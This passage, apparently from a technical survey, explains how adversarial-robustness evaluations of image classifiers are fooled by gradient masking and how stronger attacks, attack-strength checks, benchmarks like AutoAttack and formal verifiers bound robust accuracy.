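Defense-GAN uses an image generator G to turn a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. It searches for the picture G(z) closest to the input and classifies that picture instead. The original tests already showed a symptom of masking. An attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeded less than 5% of the time against the strongest version of the defense, even though such an attack can replace a 3 with an 8.

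Reparameterisation avoids the long chain by searching over z instead of over pixels. Each candidate G(z) is already an image from the generator, so a perfect cleaning step would return it unchanged, and the gradient passes through G only once. This attack always succeeded against the idealised defence, with an average distortion 1.46 times that needed to fool an undefended classifier.

The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and alters even the generator's own images, so those images did not fool it. Attacking the real process with BPDA succeeded on 45% of images, which is the partial success in the case study. The attack may have failed on the other 55% partly because of the flaw in the cleaning step, which makes the defence harder to attack than its principle suggests.

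### Rugged loss surfaces

An exact gradient can still be a poor guide if the loss has many small peaks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks with a penalty on the difference between the logits for an image and those for an attacked version of it. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released network with the same limit of 16/255. The released evaluation code used 20 steps of PGD. Increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably, and a new implementation with up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. Plots of the loss were sometimes "bumpier" than for an ordinary network.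 Counterexamples still existed, but the attack needed more steps to find them.

Mosbach and colleagues found the same pattern with the less compute-intensive methods described in the section on PGD. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 1.7% under 400 larger steps with 100 runs. Avoiding the gradient did not help much. On the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from loss values at random nearby points, left 54.1% accuracy, whereas PGD with 10,000 runs left 5.0%. A local search can stop at a minor peak however it estimates the slope, so attacks need larger steps and many starting points to overcome this kind of masking.

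In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, adversarial logit pairing did better than the methods that need less computation. On MNIST it kept 88.9% accuracy under their strongest attack without other adversarial training, compared with 88.0% for PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a released network's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from a loss surface that is still too rugged for the attack.

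### Masking as a side effect of private training

Differentially private training limits how much a network can reveal about any single training example. It caps each example's influence on the parameter updates at a value C and adds random noise of strength σ. The noise is added only during training, so the finished network is deterministic and EOT has no randomness to average over.

Earlier work had reported that some privacy settings also made networks more robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the experiment on MNIST with two network designs. On one design, with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, the success rate of PGD at ε = 0.3 stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, which looks like robustness when taken alone.

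They then used the boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. With changes of Euclidean length up to 1, it succeeded on 98.3% of images for the private network with σ = 2, which had resisted PGD, and on 19.1% for the same design trained normally.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that PGD missed counterexamples, because the two attacks used different perturbation sets. The evidence comes from transfer attacks, in which Boenisch and colleagues used PGD with the same ε of 0.3 to build images on other networks. The private networks on which direct PGD had stalled were the most vulnerable to these images.

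In three private networks with clear masking, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. Boenisch and colleagues attribute this to an unfavourable combination of noise, a high cap and the network's design. The other design showed no such plateau. When the first design was trained with capping but no noise, it was about as hard to fool with the boundary attack as after normal training. Neither privacy nor capping is therefore enough to cause masking by itself.

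### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines several of these obstacles in one defence. The network receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, and a small classifier is attached to each of many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack which fools the final layer often leaves the earlier layers' predictions mostly intact, so a vote that combines the layers' predictions should be harder to change.

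The vote uses a rule called CrossMax, which prevents any single layer from dominating. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across the layers from that class's scores and takes, for example, the third-highest result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without adversarial training, reached accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under attacks with ε = 8/255. The best previous results were 73.7% and 42.7%. They used the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised classifiers. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could interpret, such as features of the target class, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign of real robustness.

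Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found heavy gradient masking. The loss surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices constant. CrossMax also hindered attacks, because the layer that supplies a class's third-highest result can change as the image changes. A gradient that works against one layer may therefore soon be irrelevant.

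They therefore replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs on 100 images as they added each technique:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images built on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
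| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and samples, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax from the attacked version made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, and the final set of adjustments made almost as much. None of the techniques was new. The right comparison for the CIFAR-10 result is the 61.8% in the table, because the original 72% came from a combination of three such networks. The final figures come from only 100 images, so they have a sampling error of about 6 or 7 percentage points either way.

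The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the error to the projection step. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round projected onto the box around the previous round's output instead of the box around the original image. Changes could therefore grow by 8/255 per round, to a possible maximum of 160/255. Fort measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the error and corrected the results. Their new procedure saves the final images to disk and checks them with a separate program.

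Fort also ran his own attack within the limit, and a stronger version of the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Fort calls this figure preliminary. It doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because the network and the attack were both different. Both figures are far below the original claim of 48%.

Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks reveal mistakes. At a lecture, most of the audience labelled an altered image of a house "road" and an altered image of the sea "mountain", as the network had. But the test used two images and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't show how often an attack within 8/255 changes what people see. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

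## Testing whether an attack was strong enough

Researchers uncovered the masked defences in the previous section by building stronger attacks. Someone with only one attack needs another way to check whether it is too weak, preferably before reporting its result as robust accuracy.

### Routine checks

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes them in a longer checklist. Most of the checks compare two searches, one of which should do at least as well as the other:

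- PGD should succeed at least as often as FGSM, because it takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If it doesn't, it is probably stuck at a minor peak of the loss.
- An attack with full access to the network (a white-box attack) should do at least as well as one that sees only the outputs (a black-box attack), because full access includes the outputs.
- Random sampling, even with 100,000 points, should not find counterexamples that a gradient attack misses.
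- A larger ε should never lower the success rate, because the larger box contains the smaller one.
- Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference. If it raises the success rate, the search had not finished.
- With a large enough ε, accuracy should fall to zero.

The last check is especially useful because the counterexamples certainly exist. At ε = 0.5, every box contains the uniform grey image discussed earlier, so robust accuracy can be at most 10% if there are ten equally common classes. At ε = 1, every box contains every possible image, so robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that uses at least two labels. If accuracy under an attack is above these limits, the attack has missed some counterexamples.

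The flat-margin classifier with 20 features would pass most of the other checks. FGSM, PGD and random sampling all find no counterexamples at ε = 1, and doubling the steps doesn't change that. But however large ε is, a random start has less than a one-in-a-million chance of putting all 20 features above 0.5, so the attack keeps failing even when the box contains inputs that obviously belong to the other class.

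*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends comparing attacks image by image as well as on average. If a black-box attack succeeds on an image where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack missed a counterexample.

White-box attacks with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some have required a million. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 runs of the classifier.

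The tester can also try the attack on a simpler version of the defence, made by fixing any random choices or removing any protective components added to an ordinary network. An attack that still fails is probably faulty, since nothing remains that should stop it.

An attack that fails one of these checks is usually weak, but passing them all is little evidence of strength, because all the attacks may miss the same counterexamples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the items on its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. It notes that an ineffective defence could satisfy all of them, while PGD training, one of the strongest defences, fails some.

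### A masked defence that passes the checks

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives parametric noise injection as an example of such a defence. It adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers, and adversarial training determines how much. Its designers had reported none of the five signs of masking.

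Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes with ε = 4/255. The table compares a version without noise and a version with noise in the weights. In the last column, each PGD step follows the average of 25 gradients, computed with different random noise:

| Network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | – |
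| With noise | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

PGD does better than FGSM on the noisy network, as expected. Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy. With averaging, the noisy network is 6.4 points worse than the one without noise. It was also worse in all 15 other comparisons, six of which used a vision transformer, a different type of network.

The comparison between FGSM and PGD did not reveal the problem because both attacks used gradients from single random draws, and the noise weakened both. The evidence that the defence passes all five checks comes from its designers. Popovic and colleagues did not repeat every check, but their results confirm the comparison with FGSM. They recommend adding gradient averaging to the checklist but warn that it wouldn't catch every case. The checks are therefore also one-sided, because they can show that an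 attack is weak but not that it is strong enough.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Standardising the attack makes results depend less on the settings each researcher chooses. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. It combines four attacks and uses the same settings for every network.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve them. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

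- The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best point it has found. The large early steps explore the box, and the smaller ones search around the best point. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

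This rule solves the problem in the earlier one-feature example, where PGD with a step of 0.25 alternated between 0.25 and 0.5. The loss rises on only every second step, so the first condition holds. Ignoring momentum, a step of 0.125 from the better point, 0.5, leads to 0.375, which is a counterexample.

APGD can maximise the cross-entropy or a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

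DLR(x′) = −m(x′) / (s₁ − s₃)

Here m(x′) is the margin, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores at x′. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. This prevents the masking by very large scores described in the previous section. While the original label has the highest score, the loss is between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only at a counterexample.

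The denominator uses the third-highest score because using the second-highest would make the loss equal −1 wherever the original label still had the highest score. The gradient there would be zero, so the attack could not use it to choose a direction. The formula therefore needs at least three classes.

AutoAttack runs the following attacks and counts an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds:

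- APGD with the cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a version of DLR that aims for a particular wrong class, for 100 steps against each of nine classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also against nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the scores but no gradients and runs the classifier up to 5,000 times.

Using a variety of attacks makes a large difference on some networks. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. On another defence, FAB found no counterexamples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

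Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of them. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to 0.00%. In the exception, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the network's designers had used an attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences. Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks, so the smallest differences mean little.

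For one MNIST network, a proof also showed that robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the attack missed counterexamples on at most 0.64% of the test images. But its designers had trained the network to make such proofs possible, and AutoAttack may miss more counterexamples on other networks.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted networks. It automatically marks a result as doubtful if Square Attack, a black-box attack, leaves a lower accuracy than the white-box gradient attacks. Published CIFAR-10 scores at ε = 8/255 have risen since AutoAttack appeared. The best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests kept 59.53% accuracy, and in 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave 73.7% as the best earlier result.

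A high AutoAttack score can still overstate a defence's robustness, as it did for *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the defence at the end of the previous section. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is redesigned for the particular defence under test. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one, but these attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the measured robustness of all of them by choosing better among existing techniques.

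One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Its designers had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image before each of 100 steps, which takes 2 million gradients per image. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

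AutoAttack left the same defence with 18.50% accuracy at almost the same ε. Croce and Hein may have tested a different copy of the network, since they cite a published accuracy of 52.4% instead of 50.0%. The gap is still to be expected, because AutoAttack doesn't average gradients over nearby points when a network has no randomness.

A second defence, from *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect attacked images by adding noise to each image and rejecting it if the scores change in an unusual way. It can recognise two kinds of attacked image. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation produce images so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label.

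Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched for a perturbed image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images, whereas the original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. AutoAttack's losses contain no term for a detector, so AutoAttack would avoid detection only by chance.

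Tramèr and colleagues initially expected a third defence to withstand their attacks. One version uses a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class. It assigns the image to the class whose detector gives the highest score, but rejects the image if that score is low. The defence's designers tested it with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. That score can rise without bringing the image closer to being mislabelled, because the correct class's score may rise by the same amount.

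Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Using a consistent loss for each wrong class, they reduced accuracy from 55% to 37% at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. The original evaluation maximised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have failed. Its step size and number of steps had no obvious fault.

These three attacks needed different changes, and Tramèr and colleagues say that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. However many attacks a fixed suite includes, it can't include a loss designed for a detector that nobody has invented yet. A designer can also keep adjusting a defence until every attack in the suite fails. Even if nobody does this, the NP-hardness results discussed earlier make it very unlikely that any fast, fixed suite could find every counterexample.

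A weakness of adaptive testing is that someone has to decide when to stop. For the class detectors, Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% accuracy because the defence was simple, they saw no likely cause of masking, and more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only another percentage point. These are good reasons, but 37% is still an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack. Their result of thirteen out of thirteen also isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail, because they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas.

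Several of the defences were less robust than adversarial training alone, even though they included it. In one case, a network trained with an additional image-cleaning step kept 32% accuracy, while the same type of network kept over 40% without it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the extra component weakened the attack used in training, so training never included the worst perturbations. The same may have happened with parametric noise injection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training by itself as empirically robust, though it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against other types of perturbation.

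### Planting a known counterexample

The planted-counterexample test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, mentioned earlier, works as follows for each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the perturbation set, and one or more points at distance exactly ε from the image.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the image and the inner points and another label to the points at distance ε.
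4. Check that the new layer labels all of these points correctly. If it does, every point at distance ε is a known counterexample. If it doesn't, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any counterexample.
6. Run a random search with about the same number of points, to find out how easy the task is.

The new layer's scores should have about the same range as the original ones, since an attack may work only on scores of a certain size. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and does much better than random search.

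The tester can make the task harder by drawing more inner points or by placing the decision boundary closer to the planted point, which leaves a smaller region of counterexamples. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest version and make the task easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate on any version, it fails the test.

The test separated weak attacks from strong ones on one defence. The defended classifier kept 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues, who developed the test, made its task harder, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB still found every planted counterexample.

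Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed, including those of two defences that nobody had yet broken. In one evaluation, the attack found a planted counterexample for only 4% of images. The code had left part of the network in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and increased the steps from 20 to 75, the attack found all the planted counterexamples, and accuracy on the real defence fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

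The other defence used a detector, which requires two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted counterexample that the detector accepts in one version and a planted counterexample that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by accident but should not pass both. The original attack ignored the detector and succeeded on 26% of images in one version and 63% in the other. A new attack that took the detector into account succeeded on 99%, and it reduced accuracy on the real defence from 99% to below 12%.

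Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the first, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators gave it the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the modified network makes no mistakes on the original images. In the second, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the task harder.

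The test also replaces the last layer, so it can miss masking that occurs only there. And the real counterexamples may be harder to find than the planted ones. In terms of the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, the test estimates the share of vulnerable images the attack detects on the modified network, and that share may be lower on the real one.

A failed test means the evaluation is unreliable, but the defence may still be robust, just as a theorem can be true when its published proof has a mistake. The counterexamples an attack has found are still genuine if it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks failed it although they had broken the defences they targeted, and a stronger attack would probably find more counterexamples.

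### Indicators of attack failure

The planted-counterexample test can show that an attack is weak without showing why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six measurements that help to diagnose the cause:

| Indicator | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | A step without a useful derivative, or scores too large for the arithmetic | Use a substitute on the backward pass |
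| The loss changes by at least 10% on average within a distance of 0.001 | Randomness or a very rugged loss | Average the gradient |
| The search passed through a counterexample but returned another point | An error in the attack's code | Return the best point |
| The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last 10 steps | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | Change these settings |
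| The result fools a substitute network but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails even without a limit on ε | The search is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

The tester measures the first two indicators on a few images before the main attack, since either problem could make the whole run useless. The fourth indicator uses each image's loss, unlike Durgule's check, which uses the average.

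Pintor and colleagues found the third problem in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including the three named in the section on PGD. AutoAttack has a related problem. It returns the original image when it finds no counterexample, which can make a defence look more robust than it is if someone then tests the returned images on another network.

Pintor and colleagues used the indicators to repair the evaluations of seven defences, with 100 images each. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones. No indicator gave a warning on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, both of whose evaluations were already sound. On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still gave warnings after the repairs had reduced accuracy to 9%. These warnings fit with the near-zero accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues had measured for that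 defence.

The experiments also exposed a weakness in the DLR loss. One defence gives almost equal scores to all classes when an input looks unlike its training data, which makes the denominator of DLR extremely small. Against this defence, APGD left 20% accuracy with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. AutoAttack includes both losses, so it is less affected when one of them fails.

Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six recent robust networks, most of them from RobustBench. On each network, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even without a limit on ε. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which goes further than the evidence. The failures show that the attack has a fault, but the search may have become stuck far outside the box for ε = 8/255, so they don't show that it missed counterexamples within the box.

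A stronger attack may still succeed even when no indicator gives a warning. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known types of error but can't prove that a program is free of errors.

### Automated attack construction

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could build them without human help. In the benchmark, a model tries to break published defences against adversarial examples, using the defences' own code. The benchmark also includes simpler versions written as exercises.

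The best agent on the exercises, a language model with additional tools, broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%). Success on exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on research code, which is often harder to understand and run.

Even these results show that some adaptive attacks can be automated. They date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents may exceed 21%. An agent may also fail only because it couldn't get the code to work.

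## Attacks combined with formal verification

The margin at any input an attack tries is an upper bound on the minimum margin over the perturbation set. A verifier computes a lower bound on the same minimum, and if that bound is positive, no counterexample exists. If the lower bound is negative and the attack has found only positive margins, a counterexample may or may not exist.

### Interval bounds

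The simplest lower bound comes from interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. The toy network from the first section shows how it works:

a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)

f = −2·max(0, 4a − 2b) + max(0, 2a + b)

The original input is (0, 1), where the margin f is 6. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and x₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Working through the layers gives:

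- 2x₁ + x₂ is between 0.7 and 1.3, and so is a.
- −3x₁ + 4x₂ is between 3.3 and 4.7, and so is b.
- 4a − 2b is at most 4 × 1.3 − 2 × 3.3 = −1.4, so its ReLU outputs zero.
- 2a + b is at least 2 × 0.7 + 3.3 = 4.7.

The margin is therefore at least 4.7 throughout the box, which proves local robustness with a few lines of arithmetic. Larger boxes lead to the other two outcomes:

| ε | Interval lower bound | True minimum | Outcome |
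|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 | Proved |
| 0.25 | −2.25 | 3.75 | Unknown |
| 0.4 | −11.6 | −2.4 | Refuted by the input (0.4, 0.6) |

Running the network at (0.4, 0.6) gives a = 1.4, b = 1.2 and f = −2.4, which refutes the claim. The bound of −11.6 doesn't refute it, since no input in the box has a margin that low.

At ε = 0.25 the network is robust, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Interval arithmetic ignores that both terms of f depend on the same a. It uses a = 1.75 in the first term and a = 0.25 in the second, and no input has both values. Keeping the formulas for a and b, instead of only their ranges, avoids this. Both a and b are positive everywhere in this box, so 4a − 2b equals 14x₁ − 4x₂, which is at most 0.5, and 2a + b equals x₁ + 6x₂, which is at least 4.25. The margin is then at least 4.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.25, which proves the network is robust here. *Attack-Guided Efficient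 Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, gives a small example in which the same technique narrows the range of an output from [−7, 5] to [−3, 1].

The formulas stay exact only while every ReLU is always on or always off. Suppose a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output is then at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), and these three bounds form a triangle containing the ReLU's graph. Verifiers such as CROWN replace the ReLU with straight lines that bound this triangle and carry them through the remaining layers. The slope of the lower line can be chosen, and α,β-CROWN tunes such choices by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so an imperfect search can only make the bound looser.

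### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each separately. At ε = 0.25, plain interval arithmetic succeeds after two splits. In the half of the box where x₁ is negative, the margin is at least 3.5. In the other half the bound is −1.25, so the verifier splits that half again at x₂ = 1. The two quarters have bounds of 0.75 and 4.25. All three remaining bounds are positive, which proves the claim for the whole box.

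De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the general procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsolved parts, which at first contains only the original problem. For each part it:

1. searches for a counterexample, and stops with "refuted" if it finds one;
2. computes a lower bound on the margin, and removes the part from the list if the bound is positive;
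3. otherwise splits the part in two and adds both halves to the list.

An empty list means "proved". The number of parts can grow exponentially, as expected from the NP-hardness results, so real tools also have a time limit and return "unknown" when it runs out.

Splitting the input box works for networks with a few inputs, but an image has thousands, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, into one part where it is on and one where it is off. At ε = 0.4, the toy network has only two ReLUs that can switch, those applied to 2x₁ + x₂ and to 4a − 2b. In the part where both are on, f equals −27x₁ + 14x₂, and its minimum over the box is −2.4 at (0.4, 0.6). Both ReLUs are on at that point, so the verifier has found the counterexample.

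Gradient attacks that start from the original input miss the counterexample. The margin at first falls as both inputs decrease, so FGSM ends at (−0.4, 0.6) with a margin of 3.6, and PGD with small steps settles near (−0.3, 0.6) with a margin of 3.3. Only about one in seven random starts leads to the counterexample. Splitting on the ReLUs finds it without depending on a starting point.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned branch and bound, a verification method, into an attack in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. Their search fixes ReLUs as on or off, uses bounds on the network's output to pick the combinations most likely to contain a counterexample, and draws on promising points found by faster attacks. It found counterexamples on images where existing attacks had failed. To save time, it follows only the most promising combinations, so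 failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

An older approach gives the whole problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU y = max(0, z) that can switch gets a variable t that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·t, y ≤ z − l(1 − t)

The constraints force y = z when t = 1 and y = 0 when t = 0. If t can also take values in between, they describe the triangle again. The solver's running time depends heavily on the number of these t variables, so tight bounds l and u help by showing that many ReLUs can't switch and therefore don't need one.

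Zhu and colleagues used PGD to reduce this number. If PGD finds a counterexample at distance 0.05, the closest one is at most that far away, so the solver only has to consider a box of that size, in which fewer ReLUs can switch. Their tool was up to 69 times faster than three earlier exact verifiers. By default, however, it checks only the class with the second-highest score, so a proof of robustness doesn't cover the other classes unless someone repeats the calculation for them.

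### An attack-first verifier

Most verifiers run an attack before attempting a proof, because a few gradients take much less computation than branch and bound. The verifier that De Palma and colleagues use to compute explanations starts with ten steps of PGD from one random point, using the margin as its loss. If PGD finds no counterexample, the verifier runs branch and bound, solving up to 2,000 subproblems at a time on a graphics processor and bounding them with the method from α,β-CROWN.

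The verifier keeps searching for counterexamples during the proof. It repeatedly runs 500 steps of the momentum attack by Dong and colleagues and also evaluates the network at points produced by the bound calculations. On smaller networks, it passes a subproblem to a mixed-integer solver once few enough ReLUs can still switch between active and inactive. The time limit is 60 or 300 seconds per question, depending on the experiment.

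The first attack uses one start and ten steps, which is weak by the standards of the previous section. That would be a serious fault in a measurement of robust accuracy. In a verifier, a missed counterexample makes the run longer and may lead to "unknown", but it can't lead to "proved" as long as the bounds are correct.

### Robust accuracy between two bounds

The share of images that a verifier proves robust is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the share of images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

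Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give current figures for six networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images per network. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255, it proved robustness for 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%. It refuted the rest, so the network's robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The upper bounds in this table come from adding the timeouts to the proofs in the same way:

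| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

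In all three pairs the ranges overlap, so these results don't establish which network is more robust. In the first pair, the standard network looks more robust if we compare only proofs, but the wide one does if we compare only upper bounds. Closing the gaps takes a lot of computation. The 2,994 timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computing time if they run one after another.

Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be somewhat less accurate. At ε = 8/255, the standard network's robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, whereas the best PGD-trained network in Pan and Yao's comparison kept about 50% under AutoAttack. However, the 50% is only an upper bound, and large networks trained with PGD often have no useful lower bound. A user has to choose between a network with a lower, proven accuracy and one with a higher accuracy that a better attack may reduce.

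### How many counterexamples attacks miss

Exact answers also let researchers measure an attack's errors directly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for small MNIST networks in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used the verifier Reluplex to check whether a counterexample existed within a given distance, and narrowed that distance until they had the minimum. The perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack were somewhat larger than the true minimum. The same method proved that one defence, adversarial training, had raised the minimum distance by a factor of 4.2.

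In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used a mixed integer programming solver to determine whether one MNIST network was robust on each test image to perturbations of up to ε = 0.1. For 4.38% of the images, the network misclassified either the original or a perturbed version, and the solver proved the rest robust. Across the networks they tested, the solver found more counterexamples than a strong gradient attack.

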